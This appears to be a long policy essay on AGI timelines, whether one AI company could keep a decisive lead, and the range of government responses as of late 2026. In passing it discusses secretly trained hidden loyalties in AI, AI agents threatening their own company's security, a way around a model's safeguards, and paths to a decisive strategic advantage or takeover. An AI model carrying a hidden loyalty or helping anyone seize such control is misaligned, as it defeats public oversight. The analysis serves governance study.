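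Other forecasters expect later dates, but they mostly forecast different things. In July 2026, the website Metaculus, which combines many people's predictions, showed a date of August 2028 for "weakly general AI". This requires one system that can pass a text-based Turing test, a mathematics exam and a few other tests. The date was October 2032 for a stronger "general AI system", which must also be able to direct a robot to assemble a model car.

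The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The experts' median date for AGI was 2050. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, gave a median of 2047. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI must outperform 90 percent of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the typical panelist thought 80 percent likely, so the panel's answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

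| Forecast | What has to arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that a company would rather have than the world's best human researchers | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A system that passes several fixed tests | August 2028 |
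| Metaculus, July 2026 | A system that passes harder tests, including one in robotics | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |

AI could automate AI research many years before it outperformed nearly all lawyers and doctors, so a person could accept both the 2027 and 2050 forecasts. The panel's record is also a reason to expect earlier dates. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Todd, who is on the panel, forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. That was higher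 than most forecasts, but AI reached 94 percent by September.

Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 16 months after METR's report. If the same pattern holds over that longer period, OpenAI will have one between March 2028 and late 2030. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now, so the forecasts were not too cautious about everything.

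### What the leader could finish by each date

The leader can start preparing before AI automates research, and it can continue until its closest rival catches up. So

time available = time until automation + calendar lead afterwards

Counting from December 2026, a company with a three-month lead has about 16 months if AI automates research at the start of 2028, just over six years if it does so at the start of 2033, and just over 18 years at the start of 2045. Those years roughly match the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, Metaculus and the expert panel, respectively, though the panel was forecasting something harder than automating research.

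| Task | Time needed | Automation in 2028 | Automation in 2033 | Automation in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy one large rival | 1 to 2 years, with negotiations and review | Only if talks start now and nobody sues | Yes, perhaps three in turn | Yes, though new rivals may appear |
| Reach SL5 | At least 2 to 3 years | No | Plausible | Plausible, if defences keep pace with attackers |
| Build a large data centre | About 2 years | Only if construction has started | Yes | Yes |
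| Build one underground | 6 to 10 years | No | Only at the fastest pace | Yes |
| Get a law passed | 6 weeks to more than 3 years | Only in an emergency | Yes | Yes |

Two years for a data centre is a rough assumption, and a site that needs new power lines could take longer. The figure for an underground data centre is three to five times as long, based on an estimate by Hendrycks and colleagues. The time needed to pass a law varies most. The EU's AI Act came into force 40 months after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, while the United States enacted the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001.

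If AI automates research in 2028, a company could meet the conditions about the size and length of its lead only in a fast takeoff. It would have to outpace its rivals because it could not count on completing a single large purchase. Competition law would be too slow to stop it from outpacing them. But it would not have reached SL5, so it could not rely on meeting the condition about theft. It could survive minor sabotage with backups and spare chips, but a prolonged attack could make it lose the lead.

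A date of 2033 gives a company its best chance of meeting the other conditions together. It could reach SL5, complete several purchases and spread its work across many data centres. Legislators would also have time to act, and might require companies to sell their internal models, as Cotra proposes. Staying ahead for that long would be difficult, though. The lead on the Epoch index has changed hands 12 times since GPT-4 came out, or about once every four months. At that rate, it would change hands about 20 more times before 2033. A company would have to start buying rivals and strengthening its security years before it knew whether it would be the leader.

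By 2045 a company could finish everything in the table, but so could its rivals, and states could have built their own AI projects and chip factories. Any company would find it hard to keep a large technical lead for 18 years. Market dominance is easier to imagine, since it does not require a technical lead.

### Do short timelines favour a lone leader?

If timelines are short, rivals would have to catch up using the chips and people they had when takeoff began. If a fast takeoff began in 2028, for example, a follower could not build new data centres or assemble a new research team before the leader was far ahead.

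Governments might not know what was happening until it was too late. METR had Anthropic's cooperation and unusually good access, yet its investigation took 11 weeks, longer than OpenAI's seven-week lead in September.

Public test scores might not have given governments an earlier warning. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. The longer acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic had three internal models better than any the public had seen.

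The redactions are also a small example of hoarding. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that disclosing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". If those causes are secret methods that rivals lack, Anthropic could keep an advantage for longer than its public lead suggests.

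Yet the November rankings are hard to reconcile with Anthropic having a large advantage that its rivals lack. If Anthropic alone had improved 1.9 times as fast for the year since October 2025, it would have gained about 11 months of progress at the old pace (0.9 × 12) on each rival. But GPT-6.2 Astra was close to Claude Fable 5.2. Either OpenAI accelerated too, or much of Anthropic's gain was in models it had not released, or both. Nobody has published a similar assessment of OpenAI or Google, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the speed-up is unique to Anthropic.

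Security is the greater problem for the leading company if timelines are short. AI Futures Project doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI reach even SL3, the level other estimates give frontier companies, because neither is yet secure against its own AI agents. Their model weights may be better protected than the rest of their systems. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company built a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the weights.

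Anthropic's plans show how quickly a company can run out of time to secure its AI. It intends to make its AI much harder to steal by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August, it said it had not reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR, went further and said that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been passed. If she is right, Anthropic may need the protections before they are ready.

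Short timelines do not rule out government action either. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that American officials could use existing laws on military technology and exports, and could begin by asking to follow a company's progress, which the company would find hard to refuse. On this view, a company could escape a fully motivated government with jurisdiction over its staff and managers only if takeoff were quite fast. The essay's summary of the relevant laws was written by a non-lawyer and comes partly from AI chatbots, so it is weak evidence about what a court would allow. But officials would not need to win in court if the company chose to cooperate.

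Short timelines make it more likely that one company will be alone at the frontier for a few months, but less likely that it can secure that position by itself.

### Do long timelines favour one?

A company with many years to act could turn a small lead into money, chips and customers, then use these to protect itself. It could buy promising laboratories while they were cheap and wait out a merger review for each one. It could also introduce strict security gradually, which would probably disrupt its research less than introducing it all at once.

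Slower progress might also make a lead last longer. If the best models gained seven points a year on the Epoch index instead of 14, OpenAI's September lead would have been 3.4 months instead of 1.7. The leader would then have more time for each purchase, though still less than a full merger review usually takes.

But ideas spread. If the computation needed to reach a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, a newcomer six years from now could match today's best models with about a 500th of the computation. The leader would have improved by then too, but many more companies could afford to build something useful, learn from it and attract investors.

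New companies can also catch up with the leaders within a few years, as Anthropic did between 2021 and 2024. A leader in 2033 might have to outpace or buy companies that do not exist today.

Governments gain the most from long timelines. With a decade or more, they could train inspectors, fund their own AI projects, make more of their own chips and negotiate with one another. They might also use the time to help a favoured company, by protecting it from spies or letting it buy its rivals. Long timelines make a single leading private company more secure only if governments tolerate or support it.

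### What should change a reader's mind

Someone who expects AI to automate research late should give more weight to the early row if companies begin to stop hiring human researchers, or if Anthropic reports that Claude does a large share of its research without humans. If outside investigators found that OpenAI and Google had accelerated as much as Anthropic, that would be further evidence for an early date, but it would also make a lone leader less likely.

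Someone who expects an early date should shift toward a later one if the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 fails without any deliberate slowdown. If it fails because companies agreed to slow down, the technology might still be close, but an unexpected obstacle would be a stronger reason to expect a long wait. METR saw no evidence of an obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae notes that METR has little confidence in this conclusion and changed its view of the obstacles several times during its investigation.

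Telling a slow takeoff from a fast one requires knowing whether the speedup from AI is growing. Lifland and colleagues consider a path on which AI multiplied the speed of progress by 1.2 in May 2026 and by 1.7 in November. The extra speed would have risen from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months. If it grew by the same factor over the next six months, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast by May 2027. A figure near that, without a jump in computing power, would point towards a fast takeoff. If AI were doing much more of the research by then but the figure was still about 1.7, a slow takeoff would be more likely.

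## How to decide whether government is needed

If AI progress became three or four times as fast in 2027, governments might have only months to decide whether to step in. The leading company might need a government's help to keep its lead, for instance because it could not keep out foreign spies. If the company could keep its lead without help, the public might need a government's protection.

### When the leader needs no help

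If a company has a large lead but cannot secure its models against a hostile state, it needs counterintelligence and perhaps military protection, which only a government can supply. The government can set terms in return, such as placing inspectors inside the company or making it sell its best models.

Now suppose another company meets all six conditions by itself. It outpaces its rivals, protects its weights and can recover from sabotage, so it does not need the government's help. The public would then need protection from the company, because customers who distrusted it could not switch to an equally good model, no rival would have the expertise to expose its misconduct, and the government could not put pressure on it by withholding help.

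A company may also need no government help because it has little to protect. If five companies are within weeks of one another, each can manage with ordinary security and customers can choose among them, so existing law may be enough. To decide whether government is needed, one therefore has to know whether the leader can stay alone at the frontier, as well as whether it can do without the government's help.

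Governments have the most bargaining power early on, because a company will probably need state help to reach SL5. A government that gave this help without conditions, and asked for oversight only once the company was secure, would have given up its best means of getting that oversight.

### Six ways to organise AI development

Governments could rely on existing law or set common rules on security, testing and access for several private companies. They could go further with soft nationalization, controlling private companies by means short of ownership, such as contracts, export licences and security orders. A single national project would combine the companies' staff and chips under one government, and a multilateral project would combine them under several.

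The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers a widely owned corporation. Under his proposal, Open Global Investment, people and governments anywhere could buy shares in a company developing AGI, and the company would operate under the laws of its host country. Foreign states with a stake in the company would have less reason to attack it. The plan relies mostly on existing company and property law.

| Option | Race pressure | Security | Concentration of power | How soon it could start |
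|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special action | High | Whatever each company will pay for | Low while rivals keep up, very high if one pulls away | Already in place |
| Rules for several firms | Lower, if the rules bind everyone | Better, especially with state help | Lowest, if the rules keep rivals close | Months to years |
| Soft nationalization | Depends on what officials order | Better, with access to state protection | Higher, because officials gain power that outsiders may not see | Days to months |
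| Single national project | Low at home, perhaps higher with China | Stronger defences, but also stronger attacks | Very high | Probably a year or more |
| Multilateral project | Low among members, perhaps high with outsiders | Strong, but with several countries to secure | High, though members can check one another | Probably years |
| Bostrom's corporation | Low if it absorbs its rivals | Like any company's, unless its host state helps | High, because shareholders may have little control | Soon, for a company already on the stock market |

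Anthropic already resembles Bostrom's corporation in one way, since investors in many countries can buy its shares on the Nasdaq. But its founders' special share carries half the ordinary vote, so those investors get a claim on the profits without much control. People who cannot afford shares get no claim on the profits and no control. The host government could also tax the company heavily or take it over, even if foreign shareholders objected.

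### One Western project or several?

In their 2024 essay for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare a single Western AGI project with several competing ones in terms of racing, power and security.

Merging the companies would end the race between them, though teams inside the merged project might still compete. Hadshar and Davidson think the benefit could be modest, because regulation can also restrain a race between separate companies. Competition sometimes helps safety, because companies examine one another's models, publish safety research to look responsible, and make safer products where customers can tell the difference.

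A merged project could either increase or reduce the American lead over China. It would have more chips than any one company, so it might progress faster, and a larger lead would leave more time to slow down later. But China might merge its own projects in response, and might do it more efficiently. It might also try to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan to cut off TSMC's chips.

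The merged project could also lose time to bureaucracy and produce fewer new ideas. If pooling chips made American progress 20 percent faster, the project would gain 2.4 months on China in a year. A three-month disruption while the companies combined would more than cancel that gain. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause when pausing would be most useful.

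Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The project would have more resources than any one company and no Western rival with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would not have to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors, so it could keep them to itself and leave everyone else with weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, because a president can give one project more attention than five. They worry that this would make a coup easier, particularly if someone secretly trained the project's AI to be loyal to a small group.

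Good design could reduce the danger. The project could limit itself to training and testing base models, which many private companies would adapt and compete to sell. The law could bar it from lobbying or investing in the media. But these limits would depend on government policy, and the project could escape them more easily than a company could get rid of real competitors. Hadshar and Davidson have seen no plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring such limits.

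### The dispute about security

A single project would have fewer systems to defend, more money and the best protection the government could offer. Hadshar and Davidson expect its model weights to be harder to steal. But they also expect China to try harder to steal them, and perhaps to start sooner, which would leave the project less time to build its defences. A very large project might also have more people and buildings to protect than several small ones combined.

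One critic agreed that the weights would be harder to steal but questioned the reasons for thinking a merger might weaken security. The critic argued that a thief gains little by stealing a model before it can automate research or cause serious harm, so earlier attacks may not matter. With the same total resources, one project should be easier to defend than three because experts have only one set of software to check. And if theft becomes harder, China, like everyone else, should be less inclined to attempt it.

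In a toy example from the reply to the critic, three companies with 100 employees each become a government project with 1,000. Each employee has an independent 0.1 percent chance of helping a foreign spy in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 26 percent with 300 employees and 63 percent with 1,000. If government vetting cut each person's risk to a quarter of that level, the project's figure would fall to about 22 percent. The critic is right if the project stays small or vets people much better than the companies did, but a project that simply hires more people could be less secure.

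The argument about early theft depends on whether strong defences would be ready before the models became dangerous. This is doubtful according to the reply, and the slow progress towards SL5 supports that view. Another point in the reply is that China is more capable than other thieves and wants the models more, so the same increase in difficulty would deter it less. Merging the companies might therefore do more to keep the weights from criminals and smaller states than from China.

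### Why Hadshar and Davidson lean against a merger

Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would probably be worse overall, though they have little confidence in this. They consider the added concentration of power a serious danger and the benefits doubtful. In their view, the US government could secure several companies or require them to secure themselves, and it could regulate the worst effects of the race between them.

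They would change their minds if the government could protect one project but not several, or if regulation failed to restrain the race. A convincing design for a single project with lasting limits might also persuade them. Their view also depends on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 percent. Someone who thinks it is much higher could reasonably accept more concentrated power in return for less racing.

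They also think that how well either arrangement is set up matters more than the choice between one project and several. A single project could answer to courts and legislators or to a handful of people, and the rules for several companies could prevent disasters or merely waste the companies' time. One compromise would keep the companies separate but require them to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

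### Would a government take over anyway?

In 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could protect or safely manage superintelligence. He expected the leading companies to join more or less voluntarily, perhaps staying private as defence contractors do, and the core researchers to move to a secure site.

Hadshar and Davidson do not think such a project is inevitable. Rising costs may reduce the number of companies, but if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, the market can support at least two. A government can also pursue its security interests through contracts and partnerships without combining the companies. As of December 2026, the United States had no such project, and President Trump was describing his policy as corporate "self-policing". However, the period Aschenbrenner named has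 not begun.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (January 2026) considers an intelligence explosion that gives the first AGI project a decisive strategic advantage. The project could then become a de facto world government, even if nobody had planned it. The note rates a private company as the least likely to end up in that position, because the company's own government has far more military power, can monitor the company, and can take control of it once the danger is clear.

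A national project has no government above it to do this. Other countries could still threaten war, or withhold equipment for making chips, unless the project shared its model weights. A group of governments would be harder to restrain in these ways, since it would have more military power and might control the whole supply chain for chips.

Forethought thinks a project run by several democratic governments could most easily dominate the world, but it would also prefer to see that kind of project in charge. It argues that if some project is going to hold that much power, several democratic governments are safer than one government or a company's board, because one member could oppose another that became authoritarian. Corporate governance has never had to control political power, and a chief executive might outwit the board or ignore it.

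The proposed coalition would begin with a temporary agreement and renegotiate it after a fixed number of years, as the international satellite organisation Intelsat did when it replaced its 1964 interim arrangements in 1973. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes. AI might make rapid population growth possible, and one vote per person would then reward whichever country grew fastest. Equal votes for each country would give people in about 100 small countries at least 100 times as much say as Americans. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and guarantees of their sovereignty, to give them less reason to steal the weights or attack.

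Forethought holds these views weakly. Its case for leaving out authoritarian countries includes a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join. Forethought also argues that moving from one ruler to 100 million represented citizens adds far more diversity than moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion. That may be true in multiples, but representing only hundreds of millions would still leave most of the world's people without a vote.

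### How quickly officials can act

There is now some evidence that a government could seize a company in time. On 12 June 2026, a Commerce Department letter to Anthropic barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence. The ban covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably screen its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for every customer. Selected American organisations regained access to Mythos after a second letter on 26 June, and Fable returned on 1 July (National Law Review, *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*).

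The Commerce Department needed no new law. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, it relied on export rules for emerging technology and for products that foreign military intelligence might obtain, although treating access to a model as an export was new. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, considers the legal authority unsettled. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns that a series of such letters can become a system of rules that nobody has debated.

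Officials and Anthropic disagree about whether the order was justified. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards and that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the problem. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Reddie reports that the warning came from an Amazon researcher and reached officials through Amazon's chief executive. Amazon owns part of Anthropic but also competes with it, so a leading company has to consider that a rival might prompt the government to act.

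Fable was unavailable for 19 days, more than a third as long as OpenAI's lead in September. Anthropic still had its weights, chips and American staff, so it probably lost more in sales than in research. A longer ban on its foreign researchers could have done much more damage.

Courts can limit this kind of pressure. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label officials usually reserve for companies linked to foreign adversaries. A federal judge paused the designation, but an appeals court refused to suspend it in a separate case, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

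These cases support Forethought's view of the balance of power between a company and its government. They are weaker evidence that officials would notice a dangerous lead in time. In June, officials acted on a tip about a model already on sale, and outsiders would have much less to report if a company kept its best model to itself. A government takeover would also pass the company's advantage to the government. If a few officials then controlled the only superintelligent AI, the public would need protection from those officials rather than from the company.

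### Making companies sell their models and obey the law

Cotra's proposals on the blog Planned Obsolescence would leave AI companies in private hands. One would require a company to sell any model it uses internally. If AI progress were ten times as fast as before, this could cut a three-month lead to about nine days.

Such a rule would also stop a company from using a model it considered too dangerous to sell. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour in tests. Under the rule, it would have had to either keep its own staff from using the model or sell it anyway, and a company in a close race might choose to sell.

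A legislature could allow companies to sell dangerous models only to approved customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos. But if rival AI companies were not approved, the leader would keep its exclusive speed-up. Officials would have to decide which rivals could safely use a model that was good at both hacking and research.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest either cheap access to models close to the leader's best, or a rule requiring the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. Effective compute is the amount of computation, adjusted for better algorithms. If it grows about tenfold a year, those weights would keep rivals within roughly 12 months of the leader, measured at the old pace of progress, compared with the 30-month gap in Cotra's case. At ten times the old pace, a rival could make up those 12 months in about five weeks.

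However, selling weights makes theft easier, because every buyer holds a copy and a thief needs only one that is poorly protected. Selling access keeps the weights with the leader, but the leader can then cut customers off. Hadshar and Davidson think measures like these, combined with outside oversight, could make a decisive strategic advantage very unlikely if governments carried them out well, though they accept that the leader would still be extremely powerful.

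Cotra would also require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them otherwise. This would limit what the leader's managers could do with their advantage, because their own AI would refuse to help them commit crimes, but it would not slow the leader or help its rivals. It would also offer less protection against a government that can change the law.

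The third-party inspector in Cotra's plan would need records of the company's computing use to find a hidden model, which public test scores would not reveal. Test scores would not reveal a hidden loyalty either, so the inspector would need access to the training data and the model itself, and might still miss it.

### What governments had done by December 2026

The main American companies have agreed to some outside checking, but only voluntarily. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each promised internal controls on its models, a team to check the controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The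 heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting without signing.

On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an auditor and form the internal team by the end of the month. They also promised minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors could eventually do the checks that Cotra's rules require. But the accord sets no common method or common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and it does not require companies to sell their internal models or slow down.

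Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the FTC and two other officials, so the heads of intelligence and competition enforcement both sit on it. It has 120 days, until February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The Force has also told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). It has not yet changed any of the leader's six conditions.

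#### Limits on releasing models

An executive order of 2 June told agencies to design a voluntary system for testing the most capable models. A company would give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts had proposed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under export law.

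Government testing before release could help a leading company stay ahead. If the company is allowed to use its model internally while officials test it, it has the model to itself for up to a month, which could greatly widen the capability gap in a fast takeoff. To avoid this, the government would have to restrict the model's use in AI research during the test.

Sudden bans could also send customers to the leader's competitors. President Macron of France warned in June that American AI companies would suffer if the US government could switch their models off overnight. According to National Law Review, Chinese models already handled about 61 percent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the US government decides.

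#### Measures against foreign followers

In November the Commerce Department began requiring licences for data centres that use advanced American chips to supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also restricts exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If officials can enforce it, Chinese followers will find it harder to catch up or to run many copies of a stolen model.

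The Justice Department also created a task force that month to protect American AI from foreign actors and fraud. Stanley Woodward, the department's antitrust chief, is one of its two leaders, according to Novak's *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This*. The task force may deter thieves whom American prosecutors can reach, but it is less likely to deter spies who stay abroad.

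#### Europe, the American states and Congress

The European Union has the broadest standing powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, and restrict or recall a model that poses a serious risk. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's October rate of revenue, 3 percent would be about $2.4 billion. But the law mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so a leader that used its best model only for its own research could largely avoid it.

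Illinois requires safety audits, and new California laws set up a process for validating the auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. Audits could make it harder for a company to hide a lead if the auditor can see unreleased models, though they do not reduce the lead. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would turn many of the accord's promises into national law.

Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, but Trump could veto a strong AI bill. To override a veto, supporters would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including at least 11 Republican senators. Wiblin expects narrower measures to do better. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he suggests that Congress could require companies to fix weak security before they train more powerful models, or protect staff who report dangers. Legislators could also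 attach AI rules to bills that the government needs in order to keep running.

| Measure | Legal force | Effect on the leader's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | None directly, though its controls may improve security |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates policy and writes a report | None yet |
| June order on testing | Voluntary | Could help the lead last by giving the leader exclusive use of its model |
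| June letter to Anthropic | Binding on one company until withdrawn | Could stop a leader from outpacing rivals by cutting off its sales and foreign staff |
| November chip rule | Binding | Helps the lead last against Chinese followers and makes stolen models less useful |
| Justice Department task force | Can lead to prosecutions | May reduce theft |
| EU AI Act | Binding on models sold in the EU | Can reduce the leader's sales, with little effect on a hoarded model |
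| Illinois audit law | Binding | None directly, but may reveal how large the lead is |

### Choosing the least intrusive response

A government response is adequate only if it can take effect before the leading company does what the government wants to prevent. Requiring a company to sell its internal models would be less intrusive than taking it over, but it would be useless against a three-month lead if Congress needed two years to pass the law. Legislatures could avoid this delay by granting some powers in advance, with clear conditions for using them and an expiry date.

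In December 2026, outsiders could see that the race between released models was close, but not how far ahead any company's internal models were. This uncertainty justifies requiring companies to report confidentially on their internal models, with an independent evaluator able to check the reports. It also justifies binding security standards, because thieves could benefit no matter which company was ahead. Neither measure requires the government to choose a winner or combine the companies.

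The table starts from the evidence on the six conditions. More than one row can apply at once. The last column gives the point when the response is no longer enough and what the government could do next.

| What the evidence shows | Least intrusive adequate response | When to go further |
|---|---|---|
| The lead is small, or followers keep closing it | Existing competition law and public testing | Companies stop releasing their best models: require reports on internal ones |
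| Outsiders cannot tell how large the lead is | Confidential reports on internal models, with independent checks | A company refuses or conceals models: send inspectors with power to examine its computing records |
| The lead is large and the leader tries to buy a rival | Merger review, with an order to keep the companies separate | The leader takes the rival's staff and technology instead: extend merger review to such deals |
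| The lead is large and lasts because the leader hoards its models | A duty to sell internal models, or cheap access to models nearly as good | Sales come too late or are too dangerous: limit the use of those models in AI research |
| The lead would last, but thieves could take it | Binding security standards and state help, in return for outside oversight | Companies cannot meet the standards while racing: make all of them pause until they can |
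| The lead would last, but a foreign state could sabotage it | State protection, agreed inspections and a share of the benefits for other countries | Other states still expect a bid for dominance: negotiate shared control |
| The leader meets all six conditions without help | A duty to sell internal models, and models trained to obey the law, with independent checks on both | The company evades the checks: impose temporary government control, answerable to courts and legislators |
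| A company or government is close to a decisive strategic advantage | Temporary control by several democratic governments, with a fixed end date | One member tries to take sole control: the others withhold chips, staff and access to the weights |
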